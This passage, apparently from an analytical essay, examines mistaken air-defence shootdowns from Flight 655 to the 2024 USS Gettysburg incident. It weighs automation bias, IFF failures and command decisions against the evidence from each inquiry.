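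The U.S. Department of Defense denies that tracks crossed over, but it rules out only that two aircraft shared the track number 4131. Its own timeline shows that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds at about 10:22 and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 to 450 knots, but the airliner was flying at about 380. The match suggests that someone may have read the wrong record, but it does not prove it, because the distant aircraft was then at 11,900 feet and several of the crew remembered about 7,800. Some of them may have been recalling the airliner's altitude as it fell, since it passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit. The recordings cannot settle the question because they do not include what Rogers and his two senior officers did at their consoles.

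The officers who reviewed the case also disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. General George Crist, who commanded U.S. forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one item was decisive. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and that Rogers had to treat any unidentified aircraft closing on his ship as a threat. If Crowe is right, a crew that read every number correctly might still have shot down the airliner.

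### The judgement aboard USS Sides

The Sides, which did not have Aegis, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew judged it to be a "Haj flight", the sailors' name for the regular Iran Air service across the Gulf, and one had read its civilian code. They said they told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain decided separately that the aircraft was no threat because it was not going to pass close to his ship, it was sending no fighter radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and similar flights had passed before. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

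The crew of the Sides is the nearest thing to a control group in the case. Its judgement shows that the information available at sea that morning was good enough to identify the airliner. The comparison cannot show that Aegis caused the Vincennes's error, because the airliner was heading for the Vincennes, which was also in a gun battle. The calmer crew of the Sides might have identified the airliner correctly with any equipment. The Vincennes had taken tactical control of the Sides about three minutes before firing, yet the inquiry's timeline contains no message passing the frigate's judgement to Rogers.

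### How Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, at just under 18,000 feet, a Patriot battery's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery.

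The fullest public explanation of the Tornado shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of these missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

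IFF failed in both the Patriot battery and the Tornado. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and certain power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. An encrypted reply would have prevented the attack. The Mode 1 codes might not have, because a power failure could have disabled both modes, but the board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

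The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the aircraft, got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. They had followed their rules of engagement. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their exercises had dealt with generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

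The Patriot crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, and the board thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The people who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. A procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado's crew did not know that theirs had.

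### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, which prevented firing, while the computers stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. About ten days later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Ding, Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft.

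According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's fire then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher that became ready would fire at once. He either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's predicted position, it switched on its seeker, then found and destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley does not believe the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

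An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, judging that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight and argued that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

### Three deaths in 41,000 sorties

The two shootdowns killed three airmen. Hawley counts them as two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the war. *Machine Failing* counts three out of 12 because it includes a nonfatal incident in which a U.S. F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft.

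The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight successes and the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,500 for each enemy missile.

Patriot thus wrongly attacked a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 sorties, but 18% of its engagements were wrong. The two rates differ so much because real threats were rare, an effect described earlier. A system that mistook just one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would have raised as many false alarms as true ones. The task force said that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war.

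Both figures count only the shots, so neither measures how well the crews checked the computer. They omit false tracks that operators noticed and rejected, which may have been common. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, and Ding writes that pilots in 2003 feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

### Does passive supervision explain both cases?

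Bode and Watts cite both cases as evidence that delegation turned operators into passive supervisors, but the Vincennes fits that argument badly. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type. The crew did that while fighting a battle by hand, which left them overloaded rather than passive. The computer's data on the airliner were correct, and the crew erred by not reading them. If automation bias had led Rogers to follow the console and ignore his staff, Flight 655 would not have been shot down.

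A form of passive supervision contributed, but Rogers was supervising people rather than machines. Crist describes Rogers's style as "command by negation", in which subordinates go ahead unless the commander objects. Rogers did not normally read the consoles because he thought the operators were better trained to do it. His adviser trusted a petty officer in the same way. Each man passed on a conclusion without the figures behind it, much as classification software does.

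The Tornado shootdown fits automation bias much better, because the Patriot crew accepted the computer's wrong label. It is not a pure case, though, since they did check the one other source they had. But the computer had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the track, so when the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, they counted the same evidence twice. An alert and sceptical crew with the same equipment could have made the same mistake. Waiting would have been the crew's best protection against it, but they believed a missile was a minute away.

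The F/A-18 was lost for yet another reason. The commanders had distrusted the automation enough to add a human check, but the check failed because the officer in charge misunderstood what the machine would do with his order. Operators losing track of an automated system's mode is a familiar problem in aviation. Automation made this error possible, but the officer was giving orders at the time, not passively watching.

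Ding instead argues that the trouble began when engineers and procurement officials settled the designs, years before any crew used the systems. Contractors wrote the software to fixed specifications, and operators had little say until changes had become too expensive. Some of his evidence predates the accidents, so hindsight did not shape it. Government auditors, who finished their interviews about Aegis testing in March 1988, four months before the Flight 655 shootdown, found that crews could work out roughly when and from where a test attack would come. Patriot's problems with IFF were also long-standing. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises and that it was puzzled why nobody had made a lasting repair.

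This account explains the missing trend indicator, the IFF display that stayed on the airfield and the launcher order that worked as a trigger. But Ding chose accidents to study, and many systems that the Pentagon bought in the same way have not shot down friendly aircraft or airliners. His contrasting case, in which users helped to shape the software, is a planning tool that did well in the 2021 Kabul airlift, but planning an airlift is quite different from deciding whether to fire a missile.

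The crews' training does not help decide between the explanations either. The Navy had given the Vincennes its highest readiness ratings, but the crew had never been in combat and had missed two of the usual exercises because the ship left early. One officer in a central air defence post had not finished qualifying for it. The British board called the Patriot crew fully trained, while Hawley thinks the training was the wrong kind.

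Hawley says that in 1992 he wrote an unpublished first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, which warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. He says a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened in 2003. However, he also writes that specialists in his field can predict well what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how many.

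The three shootdowns support a narrower claim than the one about passive supervision. In each, the person who released the weapon depended on a single account of the target and had no separate information to check it against. Rogers relied on a colleague's spoken report, while the Patriot crew and the battalion officer relied on software. Delegating judgement to a machine can put an operator in that position, but so can a noisy control room or a missing radio.

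### What changed, and whether it worked

After the report on Flight 655, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing of Aegis operators and changes to the displays that show approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft, and crew practice against drones that flew like airliners. The Navy later funded research into how teams make decisions under stress. Nobody was disciplined. Crist had issued the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the altitude, but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

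The changes to Patriot began during the war. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its controllers' approval. The batteries did not fire again in that war. Hawley points out that the restriction had a drawback, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending. The restriction was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

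The British board's reviewer recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of any IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for better links between air defence systems and for more operator control over what a battery does, which would require new software, displays and training.

Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system is sometimes wrong, adding oversight to the chain of decisions and putting incidents like those of 2003 into its courses. Trainees now learn how to question a classification. But the courses did not become much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers out of the control station before they had mastered the job. Officials continued to say that Patriot met the requirement for "positive human control", which is related to the U.S. legal rule on an "affirmative human decision". In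 Hawley's experience, such control could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

His strongest evidence comes from the Army's operational tests of new Patriot software. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when a test departed from the script and put operators in a situation they had not trained for. He does not say how often, so readers cannot tell from the tests whether crews had become better at catching the computer's mistakes.

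## The shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv at 06:12 on 8 January 2020. Less than three minutes later, a missile from an Iranian air defence unit exploded near it. The aircraft caught fire, turned back towards the airport and crashed, killing all 176 people on board.

Iran's armed forces published almost none of their evidence, which included the launcher's recordings and its crew's testimony. Similar evidence had settled much about Flight 655. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) reconstructed the sequence of errors, but the civilian investigators' final report, published in March 2021, treated the military's conduct as outside its scope. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) tested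 the Iranian account against classified intelligence, but the team of officials behind it had no access to the launcher or its crew.

### An open airport during a military alert

On 3 January, an American drone strike near Baghdad killed General Qassem Soleimani of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The IRGC protects Iran's system of government and runs its own air defences. At about 02:00 on 8 January, Iran retaliated by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iranian commanders expected a counterstrike, so they put air defence units on the highest alert and moved mobile launchers into temporary positions around Tehran, some of them under the flight paths of Imam Khomeini airport.

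The launcher that shot down Flight 752 had reached Bidkaneh, west of Tehran, at around midnight. It was a Tor-M1, a Russian short-range system that carries its missiles, two radars and a crew of three or four on one vehicle. One radar searches for targets while the other tracks the chosen target and steers the missile by radio. The Tor-M1 can hit objects 12 to 16 kilometres away and up to 6 kilometres high, and Janes, a defence publisher, says it can intercept cruise missiles. According to Bode and Watts, it can launch a missile as little as eight seconds after identifying a target. Attackers usually try to destroy such launchers first, so a crew expecting an American strike had reason to fear for its life.

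Iran kept the airport open, and 21 flights landed and nine took off that morning before Flight 752 departed. The Iranian military said it had assessed the risk of mistaking an airliner for an enemy as very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border, high on four air routes in the west of the country, and low for departures from Imam Khomeini airport. Air traffic controllers cleared the western routes of traffic from about 05:15, three hours after the missile attack.

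From about 04:00, every flight leaving Tehran needed military approval before it started its engines, so that the air defence network would know which aircraft were civilian. This was the only precaution for departures, and Iran did not warn the airlines. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration banned American carriers from Tehran's airspace at 03:40, citing the danger of misidentification, but Ukraine was not on the agency's distribution list.

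Flight 752 left nearly an hour late because ground staff had to unload baggage to bring the aircraft under its maximum take-off weight. It obtained military approval at about 05:55, so part of Iran's military knew almost 20 minutes before the first launch that the airliner was about to depart. Its transponder was working and it followed the usual route.

### From detection to the second missile

According to Iran's final report, the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54 for tactical reasons and failed to realign the system to north, so every direction on the operator's display was wrong from then on. The July 2020 report gave the error as 107 degrees and the final report as 105. Iran says the launcher stayed on standby until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner took off.

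The July report gives the following times, which may be off by three seconds.

| Tehran time | Seconds since detection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | 0 | The operator detects a target |
| 06:14:21 | 25 | He reports it to a coordination centre, but the message does not arrive |
| 06:14:41 | 45 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:59 | 63 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 06:15:11 | 75 | He fires the second missile |
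| 06:15:24 | 88 | The launcher loses contact with the second missile near the aircraft's path |
| 06:18:23 | 267 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The centre's recordings contain no trace of the operator's message. The IRGC's procedures required operators to hold fire if they could not reach the centre and had received no order to fire. The investigators described a chain of four failures: the misalignment, the lost message, the wrong identification and the launch without permission. They believed the airliner would have survived if any one of these had not happened.

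The operator fired again because the target was still flying along its path. The pilots survived the first explosion and were trying to control the aircraft when the cockpit recorder stopped 19 seconds later. According to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, the investigators thought the second missile probably did not affect the aircraft. The Canadian team concluded from video that the second missile exploded, but could not tell how much damage it caused.

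### How a false north changed the picture

A radar measures a target's direction relative to its own vehicle. To turn that into a compass bearing, the system has to know which way the vehicle is facing. If it has the wrong north, it adds the same error to every bearing:

displayed bearing = true bearing + alignment error

When the operator detected Flight 752, it was southeast of the launcher, at a true bearing of 143 degrees. The display showed it 107 degrees further clockwise, at 250 degrees, which is west-southwest.

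The error shifted the aircraft's displayed course by the same 107 degrees. The airliner was flying northwest, on a course of 309 degrees, so the display would have shown it flying northeast, on a course of 56 degrees (309 + 107 − 360). The July report gives the displayed course as 52 degrees. The four-degree difference may come from how the system estimated the course.

An aircraft climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the direction of Iraq. Iranian forces expected an American attack from that direction that night, so the aircraft was especially likely to be mistaken for a threat.

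The error did not change the aircraft's position relative to the launcher. A line from the aircraft to the launcher pointed to 323 degrees, the reverse of 143, so the airliner's real course was only 14 degrees off a direct line to the crew. The rotated picture preserved that angle because it turned both the line and the course by 107 degrees.

| | In reality | On a display rotated by 107 degrees |
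|---|---|---|
| Bearing from the launcher | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) |
| Course | 309° (northwest) | 56° (northeast) |
| Angle between the course and the line to the launcher | 14° | 14° |
| Distance, speed, height and rate of climb | – | Unchanged |

If the aircraft had flown straight on, it would have passed the launcher at about a quarter of the distance at which the operator first saw it, so a correctly aligned system would also have shown an object approaching the launcher. The misalignment removed the clue that the object had come from an airport.

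The misalignment may also have drawn the operator's attention to the wrong area. Commanders often give each launcher a sector to watch, which appears on the screen as a wedge. If this operator's sector was meant to face Iraq, the rotated system would have been covering the airport's departure route. Experts consulted by the Canadian team thought he might have fixated on whatever appeared there. The two-degree difference between Iran's two reports hardly matters here, since an error of 105 degrees would have put the target at 248 degrees instead of 250.

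### What the Canadian team accepted and disputed

The Canadian team thought that the misalignment Iran reported was likely, that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target, and that nothing contradicted Iran's claim that he fired without permission. But it rejected the idea that Iran's account explained the shootdown.

Its experts pointed out that a false north would not change a target's apparent speed or make a climbing aircraft look level, and both speed and climb were strong clues to what the target was. An American Tomahawk cruise missile flies close to the ground at nearly 900 kilometres per hour, while an airliner two minutes after take-off is climbing at little more than half that speed. At a typical climb of 2,500 feet per minute, the airliner would gain almost 1,900 feet in the 45 seconds between detection and launch.

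It is less certain whether the operator could easily see this. The Canadian team did not know how precisely this Tor-M1 displayed altitude. The main screen on such systems typically shows an unidentified object only as an icon, so an airliner may look no bigger than a missile. Russian IFF equipment may use a different radio band from civilian transponders, in which case the launcher could not have read the airliner's reply. The Tor-M1 can carry a camera that might have picked up the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark, but nobody outside Iran knows whether the crew used one. The team writes in one passage that a well-maintained Tor-M1 should allow its operator to distinguish a cruise missile from a large airliner, but in another that the system cannot easily do so by itself.

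The team was more sceptical of the explanation for the misalignment. A launcher that moves 100 metres under its own power does not normally need realigning. Transport by trailer could have caused the error, because crews usually switch the system off for the journey, and it may then lose its orientation. In that case the error could have been present since the launcher arrived at midnight, but the team found nothing to confirm this.

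The team also doubted that a launcher on the highest alert would have spent more than an hour on standby. Four airliners left on similar routes after the reported move, at 05:00, 05:07, 05:17 and 05:39. If the radar was on, each should also have appeared to come from the southwest. Under the procedure Iran described, the operator would have reported them, and his commanders, who could see the airport's traffic, should have noticed that his bearings were off by more than 90 degrees. The team concluded that the commanders very likely missed several chances to correct the error or stop him.

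This conclusion rests on what the procedure required, since no record of any such exchange is public. It also doesn't explain why the operator fired at a fifth object after firing at none of the first four. If he had reported the four and learned that they were civilian, he had good reason to expect that the fifth, on the same path, was civilian too. If the radar was off, as Iran maintains, he had no such experience and the crew had only a few minutes to discover the fault. The launcher's recorders could show which version is true, but Iran has not released them.

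Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the IRGC's aerospace force, suggested that either jamming or an overloaded network had blocked the operator's message to the command centre. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, although it could not confirm that the operator had called at all. An overloaded network should have affected other launchers too, and Iran never explained why the units had no backup. Janes notes that because the centre had cleared the flight, it might have spotted the alignment error if the message had arrived. However, Canada could not establish where the centre that the operator called stood in the chain of command.

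The Government of Canada's team placed much of the blame on senior Iranian officials, who had started a military exchange, put launchers on alert beside an international airport, judged the risk to departing airliners to be low and left the airspace open. Closing it would have protected Flight 752 even if the operator had made all the same mistakes. Iran's military later repeated its risk assessment with the actual errors included, and still concluded that the flight had been safe to depart. The military's one precaution could work only if the approvals reached the launchers, and Iran has published no evidence that they did.

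Canada had a stake in the team's findings because it had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents and was preparing to demand reparations. Readers also cannot check the classified material behind them. But Iran's behaviour gave little reason to prefer its account. Officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, although an airline pilot approaching Tehran had told controllers that he had seen missiles. Bulldozers cleared wreckage before foreign investigators could examine it. Iran named only the operator's errors and left out the rest of his crew, his training and his supervision.

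### The claim that the attack was intentional

Many relatives of the victims do not believe the shootdown was a mistake. The Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims (2023) calls the evidence for human error "contrived, misleading, self-serving, and unsubstantiated". Its report also examines the late departure, the other flights that morning and the possibility that Iran used airliners as human shields, keeping them in the air to deter an American attack.

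Calling the shootdown "intentional" could mean that the operator meant to fire, that he knew the target was an airliner, or that his superiors planned the attack. The first is certain. The Canadian team thought it unlikely that he knew the target was an airliner, and found no evidence of an order or a plan. It traced the flight's delay to excess baggage and found that the two passengers who had booked but did not board had missed the flight for unrelated reasons. It also examined a recording in which a speaker, identified by CBC News as Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, mentioned a deliberate act by "infiltrators" as one of many possibilities, which the team took as speculation. The team's finding on intent is somewhat more credible because it went against the suspicions of many families and would not have helped Canada's case against Iran.

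In May 2021, Justice Edward Belobaba of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice reached a different conclusion, ruling for relatives who had sued Iran. He found it more likely than not that the missile attacks were intentional, and held that they amounted to terrorism. The relatives later won 107 million Canadian dollars. Iran did not defend the case, so nobody challenged the relatives' evidence. Terrorism was the ground on which Canadian law allowed them to sue a foreign state. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence of the operator's state of mind than one from a contested trial would have been.

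Investigators who did not find a plot still held Iran responsible. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, concluded in February 2021 that Iran had violated the passengers' right to life by failing to take reasonable steps to protect them. In April 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten members of the armed forces and gave the launcher's commander the longest sentence.

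Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought cases against Iran before two international bodies. In July 2023 they took Iran to the International Court of Justice under the 1971 Montreal Convention, which obliges states to prevent and prosecute deliberate attacks on civil aircraft. In January 2024 they opened a separate case before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The council decided in March 2025 that it could hear the case, and Iran appealed that decision to the court the following month. The council case depends less than the court case on what the operator believed, because its central complaint is simply that Iran used weapons against a civil aircraft in flight.

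### Was the operator a passive supervisor?

Bode and Watts treat Flight 752 as another example of passive supervision. In their reading, the operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, lacked a full picture of the air traffic and made the kind of snap decision typical of air defence. Iran's talk of "human error" then shifted attention from the system's design to the person at the bottom of the chain of command.

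The figure of ten seconds comes from Hajizadeh, who gave it three days after the shootdown while defending his force. In Iran's later timeline, the operator fired 45 seconds after detecting the target and 20 seconds after trying to report it. The first missile took about 18 seconds to arrive, and according to the Canadian team's experts, an operator can usually make a Tor-M1 missile miss by cutting off its radar guidance. The operator waited another 12 seconds before firing again. Hajizadeh's ten seconds may describe only the last part of the decision, or they may be an excuse. Forty-five seconds is very little time to identify an aircraft, but it was enough for the operator to notice that nobody had answered him.

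The operator did not need to identify the aircraft correctly in that time, because the procedure told him to hold fire if he could not reach the centre. On paper this was stronger protection than Patriot's crews had in 2003, since a second person with better information had to approve each launch. It failed because the launcher could fire without that approval, and Iran had chosen to rely on the operator's discipline instead of a technical lock. A lock that required a code from the centre would have saved the airliner, but it would also have made the launcher useless whenever an enemy cut its communications.

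No public evidence shows which mode the Tor-M1 was in. Its automatic mode can target every object that the system does not recognise as friendly. Bode and Watts think the operator was probably using manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. That argument is doubtful, because Patriot's software had labelled a descending Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The timeline is better evidence for manual mode, because the operator tried to report the target and waited for an answer before launching, which suggests that he decided for himself when to fire. Iran's investigators also wrote that he, not the software, classified the target as a threat. If so, he had kept the task that matters most in the debate about delegating decisions to machines, and automation bias in its usual form does not explain his error.

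The case supports a more limited point, that delegating sensing to instruments can hide their errors from the operator. The operator sat inside a vehicle and knew the target only through his instruments. It was still dark, and someone standing outside might have seen the lights of an airliner climbing from the direction of the airport. The display gave no sign that its north was wrong, the kind of hidden fault Bainbridge had warned about. An operator working by eye could not have made this mistake about direction, but better automation would also have prevented it, for example a system that checked its own alignment, read civilian transponders or received the airport's flight data automatically.

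The expectation of an attack probably contributed as well. Hajizadeh said that the air defence network had warned its units several times that night that cruise missiles were coming. The United States fired none at Iran, so all of these warnings were false. He did not explain whether they came from software, radar operators or nervous commanders, but they would have made a real attack seem much more likely than it was. There were dozens of airliners and no cruise missiles around the airport that morning, so a launcher that could not tell them apart was more likely to hit an airliner than an enemy missile.

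Poor training is another common explanation. Some commentators quoted by Bode and Watts suspected that the crew was badly trained or inexperienced, but Bode and Watts doubt that better training would remove the problem. The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that the operator may have been an instructor on the Tor-M1. If he was, ignorance of the equipment is a poor explanation, and his failure to check the alignment and his decision to break the rule are harder to excuse.

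The thesis of passive supervision therefore does not explain most of the known failures. Somebody set up the launcher out of alignment, the network lost a message or could not handle it, and the operator broke a rule that would have stopped him from firing. Bode and Watts do not discuss the misalignment, although Iran had reported it seven months before they published. They are more convincing about "human error", a phrase that allowed Iran to present the shootdown as one man's fault and avoid questions about its commanders' decisions. Those questions concern the airspace, the chain of command and the communications at least as much as the automation.

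As in the earlier shootdowns, the person who fired had only one account of what the target was. But the Tor-M1 operator seems to have known that he needed confirmation and to have fired when it did not come. If Iran's timeline is accurate, this is the clearest sign that he was doing more than monitoring a machine.

### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

On 17 July 2014, a missile from a Russian-made Buk system destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. International investigators found that the launcher had come from Russia and fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Russia denies any involvement.

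A Buk battery normally has a vehicle with a large search radar, a command vehicle and several launchers. Documents from the Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the crash, indicate that this launcher was working alone in a field. It could find and hit a target by itself, but the military analyst Steve Zaloga said its crew would have known little more than that something was flying at 33,000 feet. Older versions of the Buk could check whether an aircraft was friendly, but the crew had to work out whether an unidentified one was civilian or military. Bode and Watts report that some experts think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport.

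The Buk's crew, like the crew that shot down Flight 752, lacked an air picture, but for different reasons. The Tor-M1 is built to work alone if necessary, and Janes identified another Iranian launcher that appeared to be operating outside a battery in October 2019. Iran's procedures nevertheless connected the Bidkaneh launcher to a centre that should have known about the airliner. The Buk's crew apparently had no such centre to ask about civilian flights. There is even less public evidence about how that crew made its decision, because its members have never given a public account and nobody has established which mode they used. The case therefore shows how dangerous an isolated launcher can be, but little about automation.

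Ukraine made a similar decision about its airspace before Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down. In the four weeks before the crash, forces on the ground had shot down more than ten Ukrainian military aircraft in the region, yet Ukraine left the upper airspace open and all but one of the airlines using it kept to their routes. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murdering the people on board, for their part in obtaining and deploying the missile. The judges accepted that the attackers probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but ruled that this did not excuse them because they had no legal right to shoot down any aircraft.

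## Mistaken shootdowns from 2024 to 2026, with and without automation

Early on 22 December 2024, the U.S. Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The ship used a later version of Aegis, the system aboard the Vincennes. A year later the Navy released a 152-page investigation report, which is heavily redacted but contains far more about the crew's decisions than anything Iran has published about Flight 752.

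A Russian missile hit an Azerbaijani airliner three days after the Gettysburg incident. In 2026, American forces lost four more jets to their own or allied fire. Other aircraft probably shot them down, rather than missile batteries or ships.

### The night the Gettysburg fired on its own side

The Gettysburg directed air defence for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, but its crew had little practice with the rest of the group. Investigators found that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that, before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a joint exercise at sea from ten days to two.

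The cruiser Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the strike group launched its first attack on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing at ships there. Nobody from the Gettysburg had helped to plan the attack, and crew members did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, so commanders switched some of the strike jets to air defence. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors about it, Marine Corps Times reports. The group then spent several hours defending itself, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*.

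IFF and Link 16 should both have shown the crew which aircraft were American, but both had been failing for weeks. Link 16 is a data network on which ships and aircraft automatically share what they detect and broadcast their own position and identity. It went down for about three hours that evening and came back more than two hours before the shooting. The IFF faults were intermittent. The display sometimes showed old replies or left out replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode, and the system sometimes failed to match replies with tracks from the network that pools the ships' radar data.

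As the jets flew back, the control room crew changed shifts, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. The cruiser's helicopter was landing, which required the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. When the Super Hornets appeared as "unknown", the crew took them for cruise missiles.

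The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the crew of a second jet, which had just taken fuel from the first, saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

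Around the time of the first shot, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a missile. Yet the officer watching the battle for the strike group gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. He would have had about a minute to do it.

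### Silence from a faulty receiver

The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* describes the finding as over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is closer to automation bias than anything known about Flights 655 or 752, because the crew trusted a picture that other available information could have corrected.

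But in the published accounts, people rather than Aegis identified the jets as cruise missiles, after the equipment had failed to recognise them as friendly. Whether that judgement was reasonable depended partly on how well IFF was working. Suppose working equipment gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft, while a missile never replies. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a fault loses half the replies, 51% of friendly aircraft appear silent, and silence is only about twice as likely from a missile. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who had not heard about the fault would give silence far too much weight.

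In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote that the ship's missile system automatically queries a target before a shot and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. This safeguard has the same weakness. If a software fault delays the reply, the safeguard stops protecting the aircraft without warning the crew. Bainbridge's demand that automatic systems should "fail obviously" applies here, because a warning that IFF was unreliable would have been more useful to the new shift than another automatic check.

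Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources. He believed that one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, and that another had recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, so the message got stuck in the computer. He also wrote that someone on the carrier had announced over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough. If he is right, the case resembles Flight 655, in which crew members on the USS Sides recognised the airliner but their judgement never reached Captain Rogers.

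The Navy calls the missing behaviour "forceful backup", in which crew members challenge a superior who is making a mistake. The carrier crews that Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied in the 1980s were good at this, but they handled aircraft together many times a day. The Gettysburg's operators had much less practice with the people whose aircraft they were watching, and a new shift had just started.

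### Blame for the captain, money for the software

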